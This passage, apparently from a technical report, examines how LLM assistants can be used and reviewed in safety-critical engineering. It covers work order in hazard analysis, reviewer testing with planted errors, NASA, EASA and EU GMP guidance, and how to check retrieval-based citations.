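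*c* is the fraction of the AI's valid additions that the engineer accepts, and *r* is how much seeing the engineer's list narrows the AI's search. With *c* = 0.7 and *r* = 0.3, *Q* = 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.90.

The same engineer and AI therefore produce 0.68 or 0.90, depending on which one starts. Siddique concludes that AI assistance is "a collaboration design problem, not a software procurement decision".

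### Checking the arithmetic

Siddique says that the factors are illustrative and that nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The formulas follow from the assumptions, so they can't confirm that the assumptions are true, but they can show which ones produce the result.

The comparison between 0.68 and 0.88 isn't like for like, because the AI-first figure has one reviewer and the independent figure has three analysts. There is a less obvious difference as well. The independent formula makes a deduction for blind spots that everybody shares (ρ × *s*, or 0.12), and the AI-first formula has no such deduction. Recomputing with equal numbers of people, and then with the same treatment of blind spots, gives:

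| | AI first, as published | AI first, with shared blind spots | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One person** | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| **Three people** | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.88 |

With equal numbers of people, the gap shrinks from 20 points to about 15. Treating the blind spots consistently widens it again to about 19. Independent work therefore still does better, but with only one person it no longer beats the unaided engineer, since 0.84 is slightly below 0.85. Three people would reach 0.878 on this formula without the AI and 0.879 with it, so nearly all of that benefit comes from adding two engineers.

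The deduction also explains why human-first work ranks highest. It caps the independent arrangement at 0.88 however many people take part, while the human-first formula has no such cap. The ranking of these two results is therefore weak evidence that human-first work is better.

One printed result is wrong. Siddique derives the minimum AI performance at which AI-first work with one reviewer is no worse than the engineer alone:

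a ≥ h × (1 − α × β × η × γ) / (1 − α × β × η × γ × h)

The paper says the AI would have to reach 0.74, but the formula gives 0.85 × 0.899 / 0.914, or about 0.84. An AI at 0.74 would bring the total to only 0.76. The correction strengthens the case against AI-first work, because the AI would have to be almost as good as the engineer whose work it replaces. The paper also makes a smaller error in the auxiliary arrangement, where raising ε to 0.15 gives 0.79, not 0.80.

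Time matters more than the published comparison suggests. Siddique writes that time compression also affects the engineer's initial analysis in the human-first arrangement, but leaves γ out of the formula for that arrangement. If managers cut the time by the same 40%, *h* falls from 0.85 to 0.51 and the total from 0.90 to 0.67, just below AI-first work. A cut of about 8% would eliminate the gain over an unaided engineer with full time.

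This is probably too pessimistic, since it assumes that 40% less time means 40% fewer findings. Under the search model used earlier, where the easiest findings come first, the same cut gives about 0.78 for human-first work and 0.71 for AI-first work. Both are still worse than the figure for one unhurried engineer. A manager who adopts the human-first order and then shortens the schedule could easily end up with a worse analysis than before.

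The result also depends on how strong the shadow is. Setting all four factors to 0.9 raises the result for AI-first work from 0.68 to about 0.85, the same as for the engineer alone. The attention factor has the most influence because it is by far the smallest. Siddique estimates it from general research on automation and did not measure how safety engineers divide their time.

The ranking can reverse if the AI finds more than the engineer. If the two values are swapped, so that the engineer finds 65% and the AI 85%, the result is 0.86 for AI-first work and 0.80 for human-first work. The human-first result is lower because the engineer rejects some of the AI's good suggestions and the engineer's list constrains the AI. Siddique's conclusion therefore depends on the engineer being the better analyst, which becomes harder to assume as models improve.

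### Evidence on the order of work

Siddique asks for controlled studies in which safety engineers analyse hazards under each of the four arrangements, but cites none. The closest experiment on narrowing is the code review study by Tufano and colleagues, in which developers concentrated on the lines that the AI had flagged. Developers who worked unaided varied considerably in which lines they commented on. That variety is useful when several people review the same work, because three reviewers who look in the same places find little more than one would.

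However, the developers with AI comments found about as many serious problems as the unaided ones. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a draft narrows attention, but not that it makes the final result worse. The programs were only 75 to 528 lines long, so a reviewer could read all of the code even while concentrating on part of it. Reading all of a hazard analysis may not reveal a missing hazard, because that hazard may involve a driver, a road or a repair shop that appears nowhere in the document.

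Siddique also relies on a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants, in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on work beyond the AI's abilities. This is good evidence that AI can make professionals worse at a task. But as Siddique describes it, the harm depended on the kind of task, and the experiment offers little evidence on whether the person or the AI should start.

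An AI may, however, catch things that engineers working alone would miss. Raeisdanaei and colleagues argue that an LLM can get around an engineer's confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that the design works. Earlier research had linked this bias to missed failures. *Beyond Words* (2024) compared versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with two human experts on risk analyses of mission-critical systems. Every model had higher recall than the experts. When given access to reference documents, the models also added valid points to the agreed answers in about half of the scenarios, while the experts never did.

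The experts took about three hours per analysis, and the models took under 14 minutes. Two experts are far too few to establish how people in general compare with LLMs, and risk analysis in another field may depend more on broad reading than on experience of a particular machine. Still, the result contradicts the assumption that the human finds 85% and the AI 65%, and the models tested are now several generations old.

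Even so, the AI doesn't have to go first. It can challenge an engineer's confirmation bias just as well after the engineer has written a list, and possibly better, because the engineer can then see exactly what they missed. But people may not like working this way. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* describes a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar, where developers generally preferred a tool that presented its review at the start to one that waited for their questions. Their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was, and it doesn't show which version found more problems.

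Some tools have the AI do its analysis first, then prompt the engineer to look for omissions. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes an STPA assistant instructed to stop after each major section and ask the engineer whether anything is missing. It must also name areas where it may have overlooked hazards and invite the engineer to add scenarios from their own knowledge. This should reduce misplaced trust in the AI's list. But the AI chooses which areas to name, so an engineer who looks only there is still letting the AI limit the search.

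The volume of output is another difficulty. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) reports an LLM-supported analysis that covered dozens of stakeholders, hundreds of potential losses and thousands of hazards. A list of thousands of hazards can make an omission less likely but also much harder to notice, because few reviewers who read it all will have the energy to look for what is missing. The paper warns against relying on LLMs to automate the whole analysis and leaves open how to preserve human creativity and judgement.

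Independent analyses let a team estimate how many hazards the engineer and the AI both missed, an advantage that Siddique's formulas don't count. The method is the one ecologists use to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. If the engineer finds 60 hazards, the AI finds 50, and 40 are on both lists, the estimated total is 60 × 50 / 40, or 75. The merged list has 70, so about five are probably missing. The estimate is too low if both tend to overlook the same hazards, which is likely for unusual ones. If the engineer reads the AI's list before starting, the team can't make even this rough estimate, because the two lists are no longer independent.

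### Should teams qualify the tool or the workflow?

Siddique proposes qualifying workflows instead of tools. Under the current rules, according to the paper, an AI's output is either correct or incorrect, and the question is whether people will catch the incorrect output. A plausible but incomplete hazard list doesn't count as a malfunction under those rules, but it makes the reviewer less likely to find what is missing. Siddique makes the same criticism of the annex on AI tools, which the paper places in Part 1 of the draft ISO/IEC TS 22440.

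To qualify a workflow, a team would record, for each activity, who worked first and what they could see at the time. The team might let the AI go first on a table of references to the standards but keep it out of the first round of hazard identification. Analysis time would become part of the safety argument, so a manager could not shorten it without reopening the argument. Assessors would ask which arrangement the team had used for each activity, where each safety claim came from and, if the AI went first, whether it was good enough for that to be safe.

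The last question is hard to answer because the threshold depends on the share of all hazards that the AI finds, and nobody has a complete list of hazards to measure that share against. A team could test the AI on older products whose failures are known from service, but a model trained on the accident reports will do better on those products than on a new design.

In *Managing the risks of genAI through a safety-critical lens*, Alexander (2026) gives a different reason to emphasize process. Alexander argues that the point of a hazard analysis is the insight engineers gain into the system, and that nobody can judge from the finished document how much they gained. If that is right, engineers who had an AI generate the list of hazards would know less about the product when they came to design it, even if the list were flawless.

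The best reply is that engineers already examine more than the tool. NVIDIA's engineers could list false negatives as a risk in an ordinary ISO 26262 classification, and DO-178C already requires teams to account for any checking that a tool replaces. Incomplete lists are also an old problem. The hazard analyses behind Wu and colleagues' benchmark came from structured workshops of certified engineers, followed by peer review, and no standard requires proof that such a workshop finds 85% of hazards. Methods like STPA also make some gaps visible, because analysts answer the same set of questions about every control action and a missing answer leaves an empty cell.

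This reply shows that teams could put Siddique's concerns into an ordinary tool classification today, but not that they have to. Two teams can both write "output reviewed by a competent engineer" and claim TD1, even if one team's engineers wrote their own hazard list before opening the AI's and the other's skimmed the AI's list and signed it. Also, an empty cell reveals a gap only if the table has the right rows, and the AI may have drawn up the table.

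Closing that gap may not require a new kind of qualification. The tool classification could state the order of work and the time allowed for each use. A change to either could then be a reason to repeat the classification, much as a new tool version would be. Assessors could also ask to see the engineer's own dated list.

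## What conditions must the review meet?

An assessor can't check the review assumption from a signature alone. The failures described so far suggest nine conditions that would leave better evidence:

| Condition | What an assessor could ask to see | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| **Permitted uses** | A list of allowed tasks, inputs and integrity levels | The tool spreads to work where reviewers can't catch its errors |
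| **Reviewer competence** | Test results in the subject under review | The reviewer reads an error and doesn't recognise it |
| **Independence from the prompter** | Both names on every item | The reviewer shares the assumptions behind the request |
| **Volume limit** | The time of each decision | The reviewer skims |
| **Marking of AI content** | A label on each generated statement | Colleagues take generated text for an engineer's work |
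| **Recorded review status** | The status and history of each statement | Unreviewed or outdated text passes as approved |
| **Fixed model and prompt versions** | A configuration record | The team applies evidence about an old tool to a new one |
| **Authority to reject** | Past rejections and what followed | The reviewer sees an error and approves it anyway |
| **Suspension rule** | Written triggers and a log | The team carries on after another condition has failed |

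None of the official texts discussed here includes all of these conditions. Most of them concern AI that runs inside an aircraft, a spacecraft or a drug factory, so a team has to adapt them before applying them to a drafting assistant.

### What official guidance asks for

NASA's *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance*, a topic in the agency's software engineering handbook, recommends that, until agency policy develops, projects keep AI out of safety-critical applications unless the appropriate authority has approved a documented AI safety case and risk controls. NASA warns that there is not yet a provable way to certify AI for safety-critical code. It also recommends that projects document who has authority over what and measure whether human oversight works. It suggests measuring how often people reject or change the AI's output (the override rate) and how long they spend on the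 task.

In a conference paper that comes closer to the case of an engineering tool, the EU's aviation regulator writes that AI tools may not need qualification if their outputs are "fully and independently verified" (EASA, 2026). Otherwise, EASA says, an organisation that relies on the output in a safety-related activity should qualify the tool in proportion to the risk. This extends the logic of DO-178C to AI, and the word "fully" appears to rule out checking only a sample. EASA also warns that simply placing a human in the loop is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic.

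EASA's detailed guidance is in its AI concept paper, which is still changing. The latest final version, Issue 2 from March 2024, covers AI that assists people or cooperates with them and includes a section on competence. EASA published a proposed Issue 3 on 3 June 2026 and took comments on it until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The proposal adds more autonomous systems and further AI techniques. A separate industry standard on AI in aviation, ED-324/ARP6983, is due at the end of 2026, according to ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views of AI-based tooling* (2026).

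A draft rule for drug manufacturing is more explicit about the reviewer. It appears in *Annex 22*, a proposed AI annex to the EU's rules on good manufacturing practice (GMP). The European Commission and PIC/S, an international scheme for medicines inspectorates, consulted on the draft in 2025. If a company has tested a model less because an operator uses its output to make the decision, the company should define the operator's responsibility, monitor the operator's training and consistent performance "like any other manual process", and keep records. For critical work, it may also have to check every output by a set procedure.

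A TCL1 rating based on human review involves the same exchange, but a car company can claim it without showing that the reviewer performs consistently.

The draft doesn't allow this exchange for LLMs in critical work. It covers only models that always give the same output for the same input and do not learn during use. Under the draft, companies should not use generative AI where it directly affects patient safety, product quality or data integrity. In less critical work, qualified and trained staff must take responsibility for checking that an LLM's output suits its purpose.

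Annex 22 is not final either. The consultation drew about 1,300 comments, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) had hoped to finish by the end of 2026, but its *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, put publication in early 2027. The exclusion of LLMs may change too. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, a notice for a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026, reports that the consultation suggested support for allowing generative AI. EMA asked the workshop's experts what human oversight would still be necessary alongside technical safeguards, and whether some critical decisions should stay off limits regardless.

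### Controlling the tool and its output

A list of **permitted uses** protects reviewers from errors they cannot see. Sachin Bhandari, the consultant who wrote the Pharmaceutical Online column, describes a drug company whose AI tool rated the risk of manufacturing deviations (departures from the approved process). Quality staff approved every rating, and each one looked reasonable. But the model had learned from a site that made sterile products, and the company also used it at a packaging site. When a report lacked words such as "sterile", the model rated the deviation low or medium, although some should have been high.

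The company discovered this only when it compared several months of ratings by site. It now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it hasn't been trained on. This is one consultant's anecdote, but the mechanism is convincing, because a competent reviewer who sees one plausible rating has no reason to suspect a pattern. It also suggests that someone should periodically compare a large batch of approved items.

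For a drafting assistant, the list of permitted tasks might include failure analyses of familiar hydraulic brakes up to ASIL B, but exclude new brake designs and the first round of hazard identification. Engineers can type anything into an LLM, so fixed request templates would enforce the list better than a policy document.

**Fixed versions** of the model and the prompt matter because evidence about reviewers holds only for the kinds of errors they were looking for, and a new version may produce different ones. NASA wants projects to keep models, prompts, retrieval settings and evaluation material under version control. Under PIC/S's draft, a company should document any change to the model or the process around it, evaluate whether the model needs retesting and justify a decision not to retest.

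A team that upgrades to a better model should also recheck its reviewers. If the new model makes fewer but subtler errors, the detection rate may fall even as the drafts improve. The upgrade may still be worthwhile, since fewer errors could survive overall, but the team can't assume its old detection rate still holds. A team that uses a model over the internet also needs the provider to guarantee the version or announce changes. Running the same sample requests every week might reveal an unannounced change, though random variation in the answers could hide a small one.

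The clearest proposal on marking and tracking comes from the space industry. In *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs*, Seres (2025) would allow engineers to use an unqualified tool only if they can trace everything the AI generated and they record the review status of its advice. Otherwise, he argues, the tool would need qualification under DO-330, which he considers infeasible for LLMs at present. He also wants space projects to declare their use of LLMs in the software product assurance plan, where a project sets out how it will control software quality. Seres works for Astra Labs, which sells software for this purpose, so his slides are a vendor's proposal, not a text from ECSS, the European body for space standards.

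**Marking** addresses the risk that people will mistake generated material for a colleague's work. In one of Seres's examples, an engineer has an LLM write a test for a function that converts a sensor reading into a temperature. The test should compare the function's result with a value worked out from the requirement, but it gets its expected value by calling the same function, so it can never fail. Anyone who assumes an engineer wrote the test will probably trust the pass. With a label, they at least know that nobody may have thought about the expected value, and the experiment by Tang and colleagues mentioned earlier suggests that people check code more when they know an AI wrote it.

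Labels on AI-generated text should remain after editing, since an engineer who corrects two words of a generated requirement hasn't written the requirement. Labels become less informative as more of the text is labeled. When 90% of a document is AI-generated, a reader also needs to know what has happened to each statement since it was generated.

A recorded review status shows whether a statement is unreviewed, accepted, rejected or out of date. "Out of date" may be the most valuable category. Suppose an engineer accepts a statement that a backup sensor covers a failure, and a designer removes the sensor a month later. The approval was correct when given but is now dangerous. If the record links the statement to the design version the engineer reviewed, software can automatically mark the statement as out of date when the design changes. Seres claims that this kind of continuous checking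 offsets the burden of the extra review steps, but gives no figures.

### Choosing and protecting the reviewer

Job titles and years of service are weak evidence of **competence** for this task. General experience was not enough to make people reliable in the assertion experiment, nor was a short tutorial in the greenhouse gas experiment. PIC/S's draft calls for adequate qualifications and training but doesn't specify how to establish them. Testing people on drafts with known errors, in the subject they will review, would measure competence more directly.

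**Independence from the prompter** means that someone other than the person who wrote the request reviews the draft. This condition is easier to check than to justify from experiments. Shin's results suggest that a narrow request can leave hazards out of the draft. The person who wrote the request may not notice the omission. A second person is probably more likely to notice it, but Shin didn't compare the two kinds of reviewer. Aviation has long used independent review, and DO-178C requires someone other than the author to verify much of the most critical software.

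"Independent" can also mean independent of the tool, as in the DO-178C rule on verifying a tool's output, and EASA's conference paper doesn't specify which meaning applies. The two differ because an engineer who never saw the prompt can still accept everything in the draft, while the engineer who wrote the prompt can still check the draft against the wiring diagram. A cautious team would require both kinds of independence and let the reviewer see the prompt only after they have written down what they expect the draft to cover.

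A **volume limit** has to apply to short periods. A reviewer could average three minutes per statement, as in the earlier example, by spending 49 hours on the first 600 statements and approving the other 400 in the last hour, at nine seconds each. NASA's time-on-task measure would reveal this only if the software records the time of each decision. But the recorded time is only an upper limit on the time spent reviewing, because a statement can stay open on the screen while the reviewer is away.

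The right limit on review speed depends on the material. A team could have reviewers check drafts with known errors at several speeds, then set the limit below the speed at which they start to miss more errors. That limit would be easier to defend than one taken from code review or from the invented example above.

Reviewers need the **authority to reject** because people don't always reject the errors they see. People in the greenhouse gas experiment rejected less when they also had to supply the right figure. So a reviewer should be able to reject a statement with one click and leave the correction to whoever prompted the tool. Reviewers should also be able to return a whole draft. Otherwise, someone who finds ten errors in the first 100 statements is likely to end up rewriting the draft, with less time to check the other 900.

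The project manager should not be able to overrule a rejection alone, since the manager has the strongest reason to want the draft approved. There is little direct evidence that this rule raises detection rates, but an assessor can check the reviewer's past decisions. If a tool is known to get about 5% of statements wrong, and a reviewer has approved 500 and rejected none, either the reviewer missed about 25 errors or those statements were unusually accurate.

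### Committing to an answer first

Reviewers who have already written down their own answer should be harder to anchor. Several experiments have tested this, though none used safety engineers.

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge defendants with advice from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice made people's judgements less accurate, particularly when they received it before making their own judgement.

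Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, gave 199 people a task about changing the ingredients of meals. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it and some had to ask for it. Taken together, these three designs reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions compared with showing the AI's answer and an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and the benefit was greater for people who like effortful thinking. A team that adds such a step should therefore expect complaints, and perhaps attempts to get round it.

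In the study closest to professional review, *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with help from an AI. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Recording an answer first did not make them take longer, which is encouraging, although radiologists have to study the X-ray either way.

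The lost agreement matters more for some tools than for others. If an assistant drafts a hazard analysis and the reviewer wrongly disagrees with a correct statement, they usually just waste some time on discussion. But if a tool like NVIDIA's flags a real defect and the engineer dismisses the flag, the defect stays in the specification. Sending every disagreement to a second engineer would reduce that risk and also deal with the reluctance to ask for help.

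Forming independent answers could add considerable time to the review of safety documents. In the earlier example, the thinking behind one statement took eight minutes, so forming an independent answer to all 1,000 would take about 133 hours. Doing so for only the 100 most safety-critical statements would take about 13 hours. A quicker option would be to hide only the tool's severity ratings until the reviewer has entered their own. At 30 seconds each, 1,000 ratings would add about eight hours.

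When reviewers commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, the software can also store both their first and final answers. The team can then count how often a reviewer gave up a correct answer after seeing the AI's.

### Measuring a reviewer with planted errors

NASA's override rate is easy to collect but hard to interpret. If a share *e* of statements is wrong, and the reviewer rejects a share *d* of the wrong ones and a share *f* of the correct ones, then

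override rate = e × d + (1 − e) × f

If 5% of statements are wrong (*e* = 5%), a reviewer who catches 90% of errors and wrongly rejects 2% of correct statements has an override rate of about 6%. The programmers in the assertion experiment caught 49% of errors and wrongly rejected 26% of correct statements. A reviewer who performed like them would have an override rate of about 27%. The second reviewer would look far more critical because of the higher override rate, but would miss five times as many errors.

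To measure *d*, someone has to know where the errors are. A colleague can plant errors by changing correct statements into wrong ones, keep a private list of them, and count how many the reviewer finds. Airport security software similarly inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images of real bags. Annex 1 of the EU's GMP rules, which covers sterile products, requires people who visually inspect medicines to requalify at least once a year on samples with known defects, taking into account worst-case conditions such as fatigue.

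How many planted errors does a team need? Suppose a reviewer misses each error with probability *m*, independently of the others. The probability of finding all of *n* planted errors is

(1 − m)^n

To claim with 95% confidence that *m* is below some limit *L*, the team needs a result that would occur at most 5% of the time if *m* were as high as *L*. If the reviewer finds everything, this means

(1 − L)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − L)

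For a limit of 10%, the calculation is −2.996 / −0.1054 = 28.4, which rounds up to 29. For 1%, it is −2.996 / −0.01005 = 298.1, which rounds up to 299. The rule of thumb used earlier, 3 divided by the sample size, gives nearly the same answers. If the team decides in advance to tolerate a miss or two, it needs more planted errors:

| Claim at 95% confidence | None missed | At most one missed | At most two missed |
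|---|---|---|---|
| **Miss rate below 10%** | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| **Miss rate below 5%** | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| **Miss rate below 1%** | 299 | 473 | 628 |

A test that resembles real work takes a long time. If one statement in 20 contains a planted error and each statement takes three minutes to review, the reviewer spends an hour per planted error. Testing a 10% claim then takes 29 hours, and testing a 1% claim takes 299 hours, or more than seven working weeks, which few teams will pay for.

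The test is also hard for good reviewers to pass. A reviewer with a true miss rate of 5% has only a 23% chance of finding all 29 errors. Letting reviewers retake the test weakens the claim, because someone with a true miss rate of 10% has about a 5% chance of passing in one attempt and a 9% chance of passing at least once in two. The larger tests in the table are fairer, as long as the team chooses one before testing starts.

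The result must also include the number of false alarms, because a reviewer who rejects every statement will find all 29 errors. If ten reviewers find three errors each, the 30 successes give some evidence about the group's average but very little about any one reviewer.

The most serious limitation is that planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. An engineer who plants an error by changing "shall open" to "shall not open" often contradicts the next sentence, while an LLM that gets the valve's function wrong can produce a whole paragraph consistent with the mistake. In the greenhouse gas experiment, people caught 82% of mistyped digits but only 31% of conceptual errors, so a test made of typing errors would have greatly overstated how well they catch conceptual ones.

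Software engineers use a related calculation, called error seeding, to estimate how many real errors a reviewer missed. The estimate depends on whether real errors are as easy to find as planted ones. Suppose a reviewer finds 24 of 30 planted errors, or 80%, and also finds 40 real ones. If real errors are equally easy to find, there were 40 / 0.8 = 50 of them, and ten remain. If the reviewer finds only half of the real errors, there were 80, and 40 remain, even though the test result is the same.

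It helps to test reviewers with real mistakes from the same tool, but a team can only collect mistakes that somebody has already caught, and those are probably the easier ones. The team can also test for omissions by deleting a known hazard from a complete draft. This is worth doing because reviewers are probably worst at noticing omissions, but it can't cover hazards that nobody on the team has thought of. To make a 10% claim about any important kind of error, the team needs a separate set of about 29 errors of that kind.

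The share of errors in the test also affects the result. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. A reviewer who expects every second statement to be wrong will surely read differently from one who expects an error once a day, although reading a hazard analysis isn't a visual search. People also tend to be more careful when they know they are being tested.

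Mixing planted errors into ordinary work solves part of this problem, but a planted error that the reviewer misses could reach the product. The person with the private list has to remove every planted error before the document is released, and a second person should confirm that none remain.

Even with these limits, the test can show that a reviewer alone doesn't support a TD1 rating, for example if the reviewer misses ten of 29 fairly easy errors. The test also lets a team compare the review with the process it replaced. PIC/S's draft requires a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, which means measuring that process first. An engineering team could likewise measure its traditional review by planting errors in documents that people wrote and counting how many the review finds.

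### When to suspend the review

A **suspension rule** specifies when a human review stops counting as a safety measure. Some triggers are simple events, such as a new model version, a use outside the permitted list, or a later test that finds a serious error the reviewer approved. For AI systems in operation, NASA's guidance includes comparable "circuit breakers" that respond to safety violations.

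Triggers based on planted errors need more thought because even good reviewers will miss some by chance. Suppose a team plants five errors a week and suspends any reviewer who misses two or more. A reviewer who catches 90% of errors will trigger the rule in about 8% of weeks, or four times a year, without having become any worse. If they start catching only 70%, they will trigger it in about 47% of weeks, so the team will typically notice the decline within two or three weeks. With a stricter rule, the team would notice sooner but suspend good reviewers more often.

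During a suspension, the team can have someone else review the drafts or go back to writing them by hand. It also has to decide what to do about past approvals. If a reviewer passed a check on 1 March and failed on 1 April, nobody knows when their performance dropped, so everything they approved between the two checks should return to "unreviewed". This is another reason to record each statement's status, since otherwise the team may have to recheck the whole document.

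If the human review was the main basis for a TD1 rating, a long suspension removes that basis. The tool may then need the qualification the team was trying to avoid. A project manager near a deadline will be reluctant to accept this, so someone who isn't responsible for the schedule should decide when to suspend and when to resume.

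## What should the tool cite, and what does a citation prove?

To check a generated statement, a reviewer needs something to compare it with. If a draft requirement gives the brake controller 100 milliseconds to detect a lost wheel speed signal, an engineer without a source has to search the specification, the design documents and perhaps a standard for the origin of that figure. A citation points to the clause, requirement, code line or test result said to support the statement, and can reduce the search to reading one passage. It also records the statement's basis, so if the figure changes a year later, the team can find every statement that relied on it.

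Suppose a reviewer takes four minutes to find the right passage and one minute to compare it with the statement. Checking 1,000 statements would then take about 83 hours without citations and 17 hours with them. A wrong citation removes that saving because the reviewer still has to search, and it does harm if the reviewer doesn't notice the error.

What a citation can prove depends on the kind of source:

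| Cited source | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **Clause of a standard or regulation** | What the rule demands | Whether the product complies |
| **Project requirement** | What the customer or team asked for | Whether they asked for the right thing |
| **Code line** | What one version of the software does at that point | Whether it should, and what other code does |
| **Test result** | What happened in one configuration | What happens in other conditions |

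The claim that losing the wheel speed signal has no effect on braking is about the product, so no clause of ISO 26262 can support it. The claim needs support from a design document, an analysis or a test. An assistant that can search only the standards will have nothing suitable to cite.

Even a perfect citation shows only that the statement agrees with its source. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) calls this agreement faithfulness and distinguishes it from factuality, which is whether the statement is correct. A requirement can faithfully repeat a mistake in the customer's specification.

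### How an assistant produces a citation

An LLM can generate a reference in the same way as any other text, and nothing in that process ensures that the document exists. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a safer design. Software first splits the project's documents into short passages, called chunks. A second model converts each chunk into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When an engineer makes a request, the software converts that too and compares it with every chunk, usually by cosine similarity:

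similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here *a* and *b* are the two lists, and a result near 1 means that they are very similar. The software adds the most similar chunks to the request, and the LLM generates an answer with labels meant to show which chunks it used. But the LLM generates both the statement and the label, so it can take a number from its training data and attach the label of a chunk that only discusses the topic.

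Some systems look for sources only after writing the answer. For the trust experiment in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) sent ChatGPT's finished answers to a search engine and attached the top results. A source found this way may well support the answer, but the answer wasn't based on it.

### Where retrieval fails on a technical regulation

UN Regulation No. 152 covers automatic emergency braking in passenger cars. In *Think Inside the Chunk*, Zolfaghari, Petrovic and colleagues (2026) had three LLMs generate test scenarios from the regulation and compared these with 59 that people had extracted by hand.

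The regulation spreads the conditions for one test over several sections. Its table of permitted impact speeds also runs over a page break, so converting the PDF to text splits the table in two. A search for the pedestrian test may find paragraph 5.2.2 but miss the table it refers to, because the table shares few words with the request. The LLM may then cite the real paragraph but make up the speed.

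Zolfaghari and colleagues built a system that follows the cross-references and attaches the tables before it searches. These are the F1 scores, out of 100, for tests with a stationary car ahead:

| Model | No retrieval | Plain retrieval | Retrieval that follows references |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 22 | 8 | 77 |
| **DeepSeek-chat** | 74 | 0 | 86 |
| **Llama 3.3** | 50 | 77 | 77 |

Plain retrieval did worse than no retrieval in six of nine comparisons, which covered three models and three types of test. Incomplete extracts probably displaced what the models had learned about the regulation in training. Each score comes from a single run with a model that is now fairly old, so the exact values mean little. The scores also measure performance on the scenarios, not the citations. Still, access to the regulation often did not make an assistant safer in these tests, though an engineer might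 reasonably assume it would.

Better retrieval reduced two other errors but did not eliminate them. The models still used speeds that were not in the regulation and confused laden (loaded) with unladen vehicles. Zolfaghari and colleagues note that an LLM can misread a table even when it has the right one.

### Six steps for checking a citation

A citation can fail in six ways, and software can detect some of them much better than others:

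| Step | Who can do it | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| **1. The source exists** | Software | The tool invents a document or clause number |
| **2. It is the version in force** | Software, using a list that a person maintains | The clause comes from an old edition or a draft |
| **3. The quoted passage is in it** | Software | The quotation drops a word such as "not" |
| **4. The passage supports the statement** | A person, with software to sort the cases | The passage covers the same topic but makes a different claim |
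| **5. It applies to this product and context** | A person | The rule is for another type of vehicle |
| **6. No contrary passage was left out** | A person, with help from a search | An annex contains an exception |

Software does the first step very well. *GhostCite* (2026) collected 331,809 citations from LLMs and classified 50.29% of them as invalid. People checked a sample of 400 citations the software had accepted, and all were genuine. By the rule of thumb used earlier, fewer than about 0.75% of the accepted citations were fabricated. Of 400 it had rejected, 392 were invalid, and the other eight included genuine sources that were poorly indexed. Those citations were to academic papers, and the check should be easier inside a company, which can keep a complete list of its own documents.

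The second step takes a little judgement at the start, because the newest edition isn't always the right one. A contract may specify the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 even after a newer one comes out. Once someone has listed which edition of each standard applies, software can check every citation against that list.

For the third step, *ResearchQA* (2026), a test of how well LLMs answer questions about scientific papers, counts a citation as accurate only if the quoted words appear exactly in the paper. Engineering documents need a slightly looser comparison. Ten is printed as "10,00" in the speed table of Regulation No. 152, so an exact comparison would reject a correct quotation of "10.00". The software should ignore such differences but reject any quotation with a changed digit or a missing "not".

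Automatic checks become unreliable at the fourth step. *ArgRE* (2026), a system in which AI agents negotiate requirements, compares each generated goal with a collection of documents that includes ISO 26262. If no passage scores at least 0.60 for similarity, the system flags the goal and shows a person the closest passage. This is a sensible way to find statements with no related source, but a statement that passes may still be wrong. Zolfaghari and colleagues found that scenarios with wrong numbers could score around 0.95 for similarity to the correct ones, because the rest of the sentence matched. They used a different embedding model, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but a threshold of 0.60 is unlikely to catch such errors.

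Zolfaghari and colleagues therefore deducted points for each mismatch in a number or load condition. An engineering team could similarly have software flag any number or condition in a statement that doesn't appear in the cited passage.

The last two steps require knowledge of the product and of the rest of the documents. Software can help with the sixth by searching for other passages about the same function. It should also show the passages that the assistant retrieved but didn't cite, since one of them may contain the exception. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026), a paper on AI search engines, cites research that distinguishes the pages these systems visit from the pages they cite, and warns against treating the displayed citations as a complete record of what the system retrieved.

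### An invented example

The requirement below is invented, but the figures are from the speed table that Zolfaghari and colleagues reproduce. M1 is the vehicle category for passenger cars.

> When the unladen vehicle approaches a stationary car at 42 km/h, the emergency braking system shall limit the impact speed to 10 km/h. Source: UN Regulation No. 152, maximum relative impact speed for M1 vehicles, row for 42 km/h.

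The relevant part of the table gives these limits for a stationary car ahead:

| Approach speed (km/h) | Laden: maximum impact speed (km/h) | Unladen: maximum impact speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| **40** | 0 | 0 |
| **42** | 10 | 0 |
| **45** | 15 | 15 |

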